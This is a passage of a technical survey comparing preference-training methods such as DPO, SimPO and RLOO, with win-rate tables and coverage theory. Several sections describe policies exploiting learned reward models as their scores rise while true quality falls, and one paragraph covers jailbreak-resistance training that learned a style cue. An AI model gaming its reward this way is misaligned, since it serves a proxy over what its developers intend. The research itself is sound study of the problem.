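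These are the win rates over the SFT model, in per cent:

| Training | 8B, held-out prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, held-out prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored pairs | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO, stored pairs | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Leave-one-out loss, four stored responses | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| RLOO, fresh responses | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
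| RPO-bwd (another online loss), fresh responses | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| RLOO, fresh responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

At 8B, RLOO leads DPO by 7.4 points and SimPO by 6.3 on the held-out prompts. Each figure is an average of three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about a point or less on either side, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the leads. On AlpacaEval the leads shrink to about 3 points, and the confidence intervals almost touch.

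RLOO needs fresh responses to get this result. On stored responses, the leave-one-out loss reached 60.1% with four responses per prompt and 63.3% with two, 7 to 10 points below DPO. At 8B, it ranks last of the three methods in design (a), where every method uses the stored pool, and first in design (b), where RLOO samples its own responses.

DPO and SimPO are level at 8B, and DPO is ahead at 70B, by 2 points on the held-out prompts and 5 on AlpacaEval. Li reported the opposite trend with size on maths problems, where SimPO overtook DPO in the largest model. The 70B results are only weak evidence against Li's trend, because they come from single runs and the appendix doesn't list SimPO's settings.

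### Why RLOO's lead disappears at 70B

Sun and colleagues conclude that online methods significantly outperform offline ones when a strong reward model is available. They base this on comparisons that keep the loss the same. With the leave-one-out loss, switching from stored to fresh responses raised the score from 60.1% to 77.9% at 8B and from 76.1% to 78.5% at 70B. But choosing between RLOO and DPO means comparing two different losses, and at 70B offline DPO scored 3 points higher than online RLOO on the held-out prompts and 6 points higher on AlpacaEval.

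DPO's lead at 70B is less certain than RLOO's at 8B. Sun and colleagues could do only one final run per method at that size, and with 1,024 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about 1.3 points. The judge's average scores were also almost identical, at 5.81 for DPO and 5.80 for RLOO on the held-out prompts, up from 5.47 for the SFT model, and 5.93 and 5.92 on AlpacaEval. If RLOO won less often but had the same average, it must have won by larger margins or lost by smaller ones. This may be because RLOO maximises the average score, while DPO learns only which response won.

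RLOO also had much less training than DPO at 70B. Sun and colleagues lacked computing power, so they stopped the online 70B runs after at most 250 updates of 64 prompts each. RLOO therefore trained on at most 16,000 prompts, or 13% of the dataset, whereas DPO went through all 120,000. RLOO also received less feedback than DPO, although it receives more in most comparisons of this type. It used at most 64,000 scored responses, while the stored pool had at least 480,000, or four per prompt.

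Short training can't be the whole explanation, because RPO-bwd had the same limit and reached 85.7%, which is 4 points above DPO. The name stands for reward-aware preference optimisation with a backward KL divergence. Like RLOO, RPO-bwd samples four responses per prompt, but it weights them differently:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{\eta\,r(y_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\eta\,r(y_j)}}-\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(y_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(y_j)}}$$

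The first term turns the four scores into shares that sum to 1, and a larger $\eta$ gives the best response a larger share. The second term does the same with the implicit rewards $\hat r_\theta$ from DPO. Training raises the probability of a response whose share by score is larger than its share by implicit reward. DPO is the special case with two responses and a target share of 100% for the winner.

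For the example pool with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, all implicit rewards are zero at the first update, so each response starts with a share of 0.25. With $\eta=10$, the lowest value tried at 70B, RPO-bwd's weights are about +0.70, −0.20, −0.25 and −0.25. It therefore pushes the best response up and the other three down almost equally, whereas RLOO, with weights of +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, also pushes the second-best response up.

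RPO-bwd's weights are also limited. If the worst response scored −10 instead of 0.1, RLOO's weight on it would change from −0.6 to −10.7, while RPO-bwd's would stay at −0.25. This may be why every RPO-bwd run kept improving, while several RLOO runs collapsed partway through training. RLOO's KL divergence from the reference model also rose faster than RPO-bwd's, and its reward rose more slowly. RLOO's scores in the table come from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before any collapse.

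A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the crashes. At 8B, Sun and colleagues tried learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ for online training, but at 70B they kept it at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and, for RLOO, varied only the KL penalty. The 70B result therefore supports the claim that RLOO is harder to run than DPO more strongly than the claim that it performs worse when it runs well. At 8B, where both online losses had a wider hyperparameter search, RPO-bwd led RLOO by only 0.7 points on the held-out prompts and 3 points on AlpacaEval.

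### Several rounds of DPO

DPO can outperform a single run of RLOO if the developer collects new pairs between rounds. Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model with DPO, sampled new responses from the trained model, paired them using the same judge, and trained again. The win rate on held-out prompts was 68.0% after the first round, 76.1% after the second and 83.0% after the third, compared with 77.9% for RLOO.

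This comparison is uneven because the three rounds used 320,000 pairs in total and included prompts that RLOO never saw. Each round also used the latest policy as its reference model, which let the policy move further from the SFT model without a larger penalty. Sun and colleagues ran several rounds of online training with RPO-bwd at 70B, but not with RLOO. Online training led offline training by about 10 points after the first round (85.7% against 75.9%) and had no lead after the third (90.1% against 90.3%).

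### When RLOO has to learn its reward model

In the experiments so far, the ground-truth judge could score any response generated during RLOO training. To imitate the case where only the labelled pairs are available, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the 120,000 stored pairs, starting from the SFT model, and used only its scores to train RLOO. The original judge still decided the final win rates. RLOO's win rate fell from 77.9% to 57.3% at 8B and from 78.5% to 52.6% at 70B. DPO needs no reward model, so its win rates stayed at 70.5% at 8B and 81.7% at 70B.

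Part of the reason is that RLOO loses its information advantage when a learned reward model replaces the judge. If the judge scores each fresh response, RLOO gets new information about the judge's preferences, while DPO has only the stored comparisons. A learned reward model has no information about the judge beyond its training data, so its scores for fresh responses are extrapolations. They become less reliable as the policy moves away from the SFT model that generated the training responses.

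Online training also amplifies the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model gives the worst response in the example pool a score of 1.3 instead of 0.1. The response's advantage changes from −0.6 to +0.6, the highest in the group, so RLOO makes it more likely. Later samples will contain more responses of this kind, and the reward model will overrate those too. DPO doesn't have this feedback loop because its pairs are fixed. In this experiment its labels also came directly from the judge, so none of them were wrong.

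Sun and colleagues observed this during training, as the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the pattern as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The 57.3% may also overstate RLOO's performance. The study's standard procedure was to keep the checkpoint with the highest validation score from the ground-truth judge. If these runs followed it, the judge's scores were used to choose a checkpoint from before the runs got worse, which a developer without access to the judge could not do.

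A later, smaller-scale experiment shows how much the result depends on when training stops. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so is close to RLOO. At their best, Dr. GRPO had a win rate of 55.8% and DPO 52.3%. By the end of training, Dr. GRPO had dropped to 21.0% and DPO only to 49.2%. The paper's own online method, which gives some responses less weight to guard against reward-model errors, finished at 60.0%. Online training with a learned reward model can therefore beat DPO if something limits the damage from the reward model's errors.

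#### A better reward model changes the ranking

In a small study, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning*, Han and Zhang (2025) changed only the reward model that RLOO used. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with three small reward models in turn, all trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and scored the results with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model. RLOO scored 69.5% with the best of the three and about 53% with the other two. DPO scored 60.5% with full fine-tuning and 66.5% with LoRA, so whether RLOO beat it depended on the reward model. With 200 test prompts, the sampling error is over 3 points, so RLOO's 3-point lead over the LoRA version of DPO isn't reliable, but the 16-point gap between the best reward model and the other two is.

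An online method can outperform DPO even when its reward model is trained on exactly the same pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same data. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher for all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. PPO did better in coding, safety and reasoning, and worse in truthfulness.

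Two differences from the NVIDIA experiment by Sun and colleagues may explain why PPO still performed well. First, people or other models wrote most of the responses in these public datasets, so the policy first got feedback on its own responses during online training. In the NVIDIA experiment, the stored pairs already came from the SFT model. Second, the benchmarks tested skills such as maths and coding, whereas Sun and colleagues had the original labeller judge the responses, which tests more directly whether errors in a learned reward model have made the policy worse.

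### RLOO with a strong learned reward model

The largest reported lead for RLOO over DPO comes from a different NVIDIA study, which also relied on a learned reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected human comparisons of responses and trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with DPO on 6,766 pairs. They also trained a reward model of the same size, first on human ratings of single responses and then on the comparisons. This reward model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer picks the better of two responses. The method they call REINFORCE is RLOO, since it samples four responses per prompt and uses a leave-one-out baseline, with a KL penalty inside the reward.

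| Model | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Mean response length (characters) | Compute (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 | |
| DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 | 16 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 | 50 |
| RLOO | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 | 64 |

RLOO beat DPO by 32 points on Arena-Hard and 17 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Two variants of DPO that took account of how strongly annotators preferred the winning response did no better on Arena-Hard. RLOO's responses were 46% longer than DPO's, which may explain part of its lead on Arena-Hard, but its lead on AlpacaEval suggests that length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

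The quality of the reward model probably explains much of the contrast with the 57.3% that Sun and colleagues found. Their 8B reward model started from an SFT model of the same size and was trained on comparisons alone. Wang and colleagues started theirs from a strong instruction-tuned model and used both ratings and comparisons. They also tested a weaker reward model, although only with PPO. When the reward model's RewardBench score was 88.8% instead of 94.1%, PPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 58.6% to 49.3%, below that of the starting model.

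The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge their models, but they warn that it may be unable to assess responses from models stronger than itself. If the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo overrated the same features, such as thorough-looking formatting, a model trained with RLOO could exploit them and still score well. Sun and colleagues would have caught such an error because their judge had also written the labels.

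DPO was also trained on less information. Its pairs came from other models, so they contained few of Llama 3.1's own mistakes, and it was not trained on the ratings that went into the reward model. This is a design (b) comparison with unequal data, so its result applies to the two complete recipes. RLOO's recipe took four times as much computing as DPO's, or about six times with the reward model's two stages included.

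### RLOO and DPO in 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, compared DPO and RLOO on the same prompts with the same reward model. Both methods started from Aya 23 8B, which had been through SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. Each DPO pair contained a response from Command, which works mainly in English, translated into the prompt's language, and a response that Command R+ wrote directly in that language. The reward model picked the preferred response. RLOO sampled two fresh responses per prompt, which the same reward model scored.

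GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 prompts in every language. Because ties were possible, the table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points:

| Training data | All 23 languages: DPO | RLOO | English: DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
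| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 | 26.5 | 18.0 |

Averaged over all languages, RLOO did better than DPO with every set of training data. It also carried over better to languages missing from the training data. After training on five languages, it won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18, against 43.3% for DPO. In English, RLOO and DPO each led twice. With only 200 English prompts, the sampling error on each gap is about 6 points, so none of the four is reliable by itself.

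The way Dang and colleagues built DPO's preference pairs may explain much of the gap between DPO and RLOO. The translated response lost 91% of the time, so outside English, most pairs trained the model to prefer directly written text to machine translation. Aya doesn't translate its answers from English, so it had less to gain from this than from feedback on its own responses. The English pairs contained no translated text, and DPO did about as well as RLOO in English.

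The DPO model may also have moved less from its starting point, because it was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.01 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for RLOO. However, Dang and colleagues chose these values after searching over both settings for each method.

More data helped DPO but not RLOO. When the 23-language dataset grew from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts, DPO's win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2%, while RLOO's fell from 54.0% to 53.4%. On the larger dataset, RLOO's performance dropped markedly after half a pass through the data, so the 53.4% comes from an earlier checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model, which may be easier to exploit in some languages than in others. If so, this happened even with a good reward model, which agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of comparisons.

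### Google's ranking of 17 algorithms

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons, with over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It includes DPO, run online with new preferences collected during training, but not SimPO or RLOO. The ranked methods most similar to RLOO are GRPO, with groups of 10 or 20 responses, and REINFORCE with a baseline.

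One direct test suggests that GRPO is a reasonable stand-in for RLOO. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained to find the right element on a computer screen averaged 65.7% with RLOO and 65.3% with GRPO.

These are the win rates over the SFT model in per cent, as judged by Gemma models of two sizes:

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Helpful and harmless chat, 2B judge | Helpful and harmless chat, 7B judge |
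|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (online) | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |

RLOO, DPO and SimPO all rank near the top, and the data don't show which is best. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its sampling error is more than 3 points, and the order changes with the task and the judge. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge is right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's win rate of 75% is higher than that, so either it was lucky or the judge's errors tend to favour the trained model.

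DPO also trained on fresh responses, so this is a design (c) comparison, and the near tie is informative despite the noise. RLOO beat DPO by a large margin at 8B in Sun and colleagues' experiment and at 70B in Wang and colleagues', but in both comparisons only RLOO had fresh responses.

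## Does the advantage of on-policy training come from fresh responses or from the loss?

Most of the advantage comes from fresh responses. When researchers keep DPO's loss but have the policy write new responses during training, DPO usually improves by much more than the gap that remains between it and GRPO. The loss matters more when the responses are stored, because DPO works better on stored responses than losses closer to RLOO's do. Fresh responses help only if the policy writes well enough to learn from its own responses, and a weak model can gain more from other models' responses than from its own.

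Three runs are enough to separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the loss: DPO on stored responses, DPO on fresh responses, and a policy-gradient method on fresh responses. The first two runs differ only in their responses, and the last two differ only in their loss.

### From offline to online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues did all three runs and added semi-online runs, which refresh the response-generating model every $s$ updates. At $s=100$, a response can come from a policy up to 99 updates old. Even the offline runs use responses from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

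The maths runs drew on about 260,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. A program compared each final answer with the known one and marked it right or wrong. DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, while GRPO learned from the whole group of eight. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 |
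| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Fresh responses add 5.0 points to DPO's score on MATH500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath, while changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO moves either score by less than a point. The semi-online runs did as well as the fully online one, so refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough. Semi-online training is also easier to run efficiently, because the generator can produce all the responses needed between refreshes in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on the sum of a DPO loss and the GRPO loss, and found no substantial difference in reward.

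For open-ended requests they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results, given here as win rates in per cent:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
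| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training DPO online instead of offline raises its score by 12 to 30 points. Online DPO beats GRPO by 4 to 8 points on three of the measures and trails it by 4 on the other. On this task, too, the source of the responses affects the score several times as much as the loss does.

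The open-ended runs are the cleaner test because their reference model stayed fixed and their DPO settings were the same at every interval, so only the responses differed. In the maths runs, the reference model stayed fixed offline but was updated along with the generator in the semi-online and online runs, so the policy could move further from its starting point without a growing penalty. Some of the maths gain may come from that difference. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model because online runs with a fixed one risked collapsing into very short answers.

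How stale the responses can get before training suffers depends on the task. An interval of 100 updates was harmless in maths but made training too unstable on the open-ended prompts. One likely reason is the size of the prompt set. A hundred maths updates use 6,400 problems, a small fraction of the collection, whereas a hundred open-ended updates go through the 1,000 prompts about three times.

### The loss matters more on stored responses

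*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reports experiments in which three losses each trained on stored and on fresh responses. All runs started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the same prompts and reward model. Besides DPO, the losses were preference distillation, which replaces DPO's win-or-lose label with a win probability computed from the two scores, and REBEL. REBEL fits differences in log-ratio to differences in score, so it is the two-response version of the squared loss that has RLOO's gradient, except that the previous round's policy serves as the reference. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%. After three passes or rounds (five for REBEL), the win rates were:

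| Loss | Stored responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 42.9 |

The three losses differ by up to 7 points on stored responses but by only 2.5 on fresh ones. DPO gains 4 points from fresh responses and REBEL gains 9. The NVIDIA experiment in the previous section fits this pattern at 8B, where the leave-one-out loss gained 18 points from fresh responses, although at 70B it gained only 2. The benefit of fresh responses therefore depends on the loss, so a single split into a data effect and a loss effect won't hold for every method.

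Repeating stored data also has diminishing returns. In a summarisation test in the same paper, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO for five passes over its own first-round responses. Its win rate levelled off early and fell after the first pass, while DPO with new responses each round reached a much higher win rate.

### Five explanations from 2024

In those experiments the scorer rates every new response, so online training also gets more feedback. Tang and colleagues had removed that advantage in 2024. Their online runs got feedback only from a preference model (which picks the better of two responses) trained on the same stored pairs that the offline runs used. A larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, had labelled those pairs and served as the ground-truth judge. Most policies had 770 million parameters, and the loss was IPO throughout.

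Online training still reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The online runs did this with one fixed setting, while the offline runs had a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths. Both kinds of run over-optimised and got worse after their peak.

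Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

The first explanation was that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on the same pairs. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run. Random order was little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So on most tasks, having the right responses in the dataset wasn't enough, and the policy also had to train on them at roughly the right time.

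The second was that the stored responses were too poor. The researchers replaced them with pairs written by the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate. A policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that wrote them.

A third possible explanation was that offline policies are bad at telling good responses from bad. They did rank pairs less accurately than the separate preference model. But a policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of its responses, and the online policies, which produced the best responses, ranked the stored pairs correctly slightly less than half the time.

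To test whether the online advantage came from contrasting the better response with the worse one, they switched to a loss that only imitates the better one. Online training still did better, except on the chat data. With this loss, however, training on shuffled online data did about as well as training online, so variety in the data explained much more of the gap than it had with the contrastive loss.

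Finally, they scaled the policy up to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of the three tasks, which suggests that larger models depend less on seeing responses in their original order. The first result may therefore not apply to current models.

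Stored pairs did work better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training starts. A pair with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online policy was more useful than a pair from an early and a late online policy, even though the second pair had better responses.

### When other models' responses work better

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the policy's responses were refreshed. Several studies from 2025 instead examined which models should write the pool of responses. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the NVIDIA group, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public set of responses by many models, or from the policy at the start of that round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds.

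The table shows the percentage-point change in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate over one round. The second column shows how often PairRM preferred the policy's own responses to the UltraFeedback ones before that round.

| Policy at the start of the round | Own responses preferred | Gain from UltraFeedback pairs | Gain from own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
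| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr after a round on its own responses | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |

Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes good responses, so it needs varied responses from elsewhere to learn what scores well. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes good responses and learns more from comparing high-quality ones. They use the second column to tell the stages apart, and recommend switching to the policy's own responses when it is above 50%. This rule is right in four of the five rows. They attribute its failure in the last row to the low quality of Zephyr's own responses, which lost to the UltraFeedback ones when they used a length-controlled comparison instead.

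They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. The gain was 5.4 points at the start and 8.6 after a round on UltraFeedback. The pairs were off-policy both times, so the difference supports the idea that what helps a model changes during training. But Zephyr's own responses gave a larger gain in the second round (12.5 points), so quality may not be all that matters in that round. The evidence for the first stage comes mostly from Zephyr, because Phi-2 never scored above 6.5%, too close to zero for differences of a point or two to mean much.

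The advantage also depends on the kind of task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs or on pairs from the starting model, and divided the AlpacaEval questions by topic. Training on the model's own responses scored 5.7 points higher in maths and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. Overall the two sources were almost level, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for UltraFeedback. An equal mixture of the two reached 29.4% with the same number of pairs. With a weaker starting model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, the mixture led by more, scoring 20.6% against 15.2% for the model's own responses and 14.2% for UltraFeedback.

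The two experiments use "on-policy" differently, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the large gains on open-ended requests in the Lanchantin study. Li and Khashabi sampled from the starting model only once, so their on-policy data correspond to Lanchantin and colleagues' *offline* run. A fixed pool of the model's own responses may help little on creative tasks even if frequently refreshing the pool helps a lot. The topic results also come from small parts of an 805-question benchmark, so the losses of about 3 points are uncertain.

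#### Fresh winners and fresh losers

Freshness may matter more for one response in a pair than for the other. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by reward-model score and trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on different winner-loser pairs. When the worst response was always the loser, improving the winner from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the winner, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was the loser.

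Improving the preferred response also widens the score gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed similar, but widening the gap with the same preferred responses added only about 1.

They then kept the best stored responses as winners and sampled the losers from the current policy throughout training. The result was 37.6%, barely above the 36.5% with stored losers, and plain SFT on the same winners reached 35.8%. The mathematics explains why these are so close. When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid in DPO's gradient stays near 0.5, and the average gradient is roughly

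$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, by the same identity that lets RLOO subtract a baseline. The rest of the update trains the model to imitate the winners, with a small correction that acts as a KL penalty. The model therefore learns very little from randomly drawn fresh losers alone.

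In fully online DPO, the scorer picks both the winner and the loser from the policy's own responses. The loser is then no longer a random sample, so its term doesn't vanish. The winners also improve as the policy does, while stored winners stay the same. This may be why refreshing whole pairs helped so much in the Lanchantin study while refreshing losers alone did not. Even a little on-policy data can be useful if the stored winners are good. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality winners, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones.

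Using a stronger model's responses as the winners can backfire in safety training. *More is Less* (2025) compared ways of creating DPO pairs to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Models that learned only from their own responses resisted best. When the winners came from a stronger model and the losers from the model itself, safety became significantly worse, although scores on general tasks hardly changed. The training loss fell quickly in these runs, which suggests that the models had learned to tell the responses apart by an easy cue, such as writing style, and not by what makes an answer safe. Style is a much weaker cue when both responses come from the same model.

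### What coverage explains

Theorists describe the weakness of stored data in terms of coverage, or how well the pool represents the responses a trained policy might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, so the pool contains only A and B. A and B are equally good, so the optimal policy also writes each 50% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B. A policy that writes A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10% therefore has the same loss as the optimal one, but its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

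The problem remains even if training gets each implicit reward almost right. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the rewards of A and B lets their total probability fall to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, and the rest can go to C. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO has no performance guarantee in such cases. To get one, it needs global coverage: a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

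for every response and every possible policy $\pi$. The pool's author must therefore give some reasonable probability to anything the trained model could write.

Online reinforcement learning needs this only for policies near the reference model, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. As soon as the policy starts to write C, the penalty rises. The penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the reference model. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most $2R$, so any policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the objective has a KL divergence from it of at most $2R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20.

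The theorems show which method needs less from its data, but give little indication of how large the difference is in practice. Real language models give every response some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite but enormous. For the 120-token response with a log-probability of −96 in the earlier example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $e^{96}$, or about $5\times10^{41}$. No pool comes close to satisfying a useful version of the condition, yet offline DPO still works fairly well.

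One reason is that a language model doesn't learn about each response separately. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three equally likely responses whose features lie on a line, with B halfway between A and C. If the pool shows only that B beats A, training moves the model in the direction from A to B, which raises the probability of C most. This helps if C is a better response that the pool lacks, but it does harm if C is bad, and sampling from the policy would show whether C is good or bad.

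If the coverage argument is right, fresh responses should help even without scores, because they show where the policy has drifted. Song and colleagues built HyPO on this idea. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and a KL penalty to unscored fresh responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose less, from 28.4% to 30.7%. When Li and Khashabi tried HyPO on UltraFeedback, it added 4 points to offline DPO with Tülu 3 and nothing with Llama 3.1. Knowing where the policy has drifted therefore helps, but by much less than the 12 to 30 points that scored fresh responses added in the Lanchantin study.

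#### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement* argues that the main benefit of online DPO is that coverage changes. The first batch moves the policy closer to the optimum, the next batch comes from that better policy and so says more about the responses that matter, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves this for a simplified model in which a response's log-probability depends linearly on a set of features. Let $C$ measure how badly the starting policy covers the optimal one, $R$ how far apart they can be, and $\varepsilon$ the error that training may leave. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons needed is

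$$\text{offline: at least }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{online: about }\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With $C=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives a million comparisons offline and about 46,000 online. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons needed offline, but online it adds comparisons only until the policy has improved.

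Both methods still need about $C$ comparisons before they learn anything reliable. If the starting policy almost never writes a good response, sampling from it is a slow way to find one, which agrees with the results for Phi-2 and the first round of Zephyr. The paper's remedy is to draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover the possible responses. In theory, two rounds are then enough. UltraFeedback wasn't designed to provide this coverage, but its variety may have a similar effect in the mixtures that worked best for Li and Khashabi.

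The theory fails to predict one of Tang and colleagues' results. In its version of online DPO, each round fits a new policy to the latest batch alone, with the original reference model. The last batch should therefore be enough to train a model that skipped the earlier rounds. Tang and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained the SFT model on pairs from the finished online policy, and it barely improved. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but a real run takes a limited number of small steps from the starting model. Responses that the model would almost never write seem to be of little use in those steps, however good they are, and a policy that generates its own data always trains on responses it can already produce.

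## How many responses per prompt does each method need?

DPO and SimPO need two responses per prompt for each update, and RLOO needs at least two. DPO and SimPO benefit from a larger pool to choose from, while RLOO benefits from larger groups mainly in long training runs. Papers often use the same letter for the number of responses that enter an update and the number sampled before any selection. Here, K is the number that enter an update and N is the number sampled. K is always 2 for DPO and SimPO, while K equals N for RLOO because it trains on every response it samples.

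RLOO can't save compute by sampling 16 responses and training on only the best and worst. Its gradient estimate is right on average because the responses are a random sample from the policy, and keeping only two chosen by score would bias it.

### Choosing a pair from a larger pool

Sampling more responses gives DPO and SimPO a better winner and a worse loser. If scores follow a bell curve, these are the average results in standard deviations:

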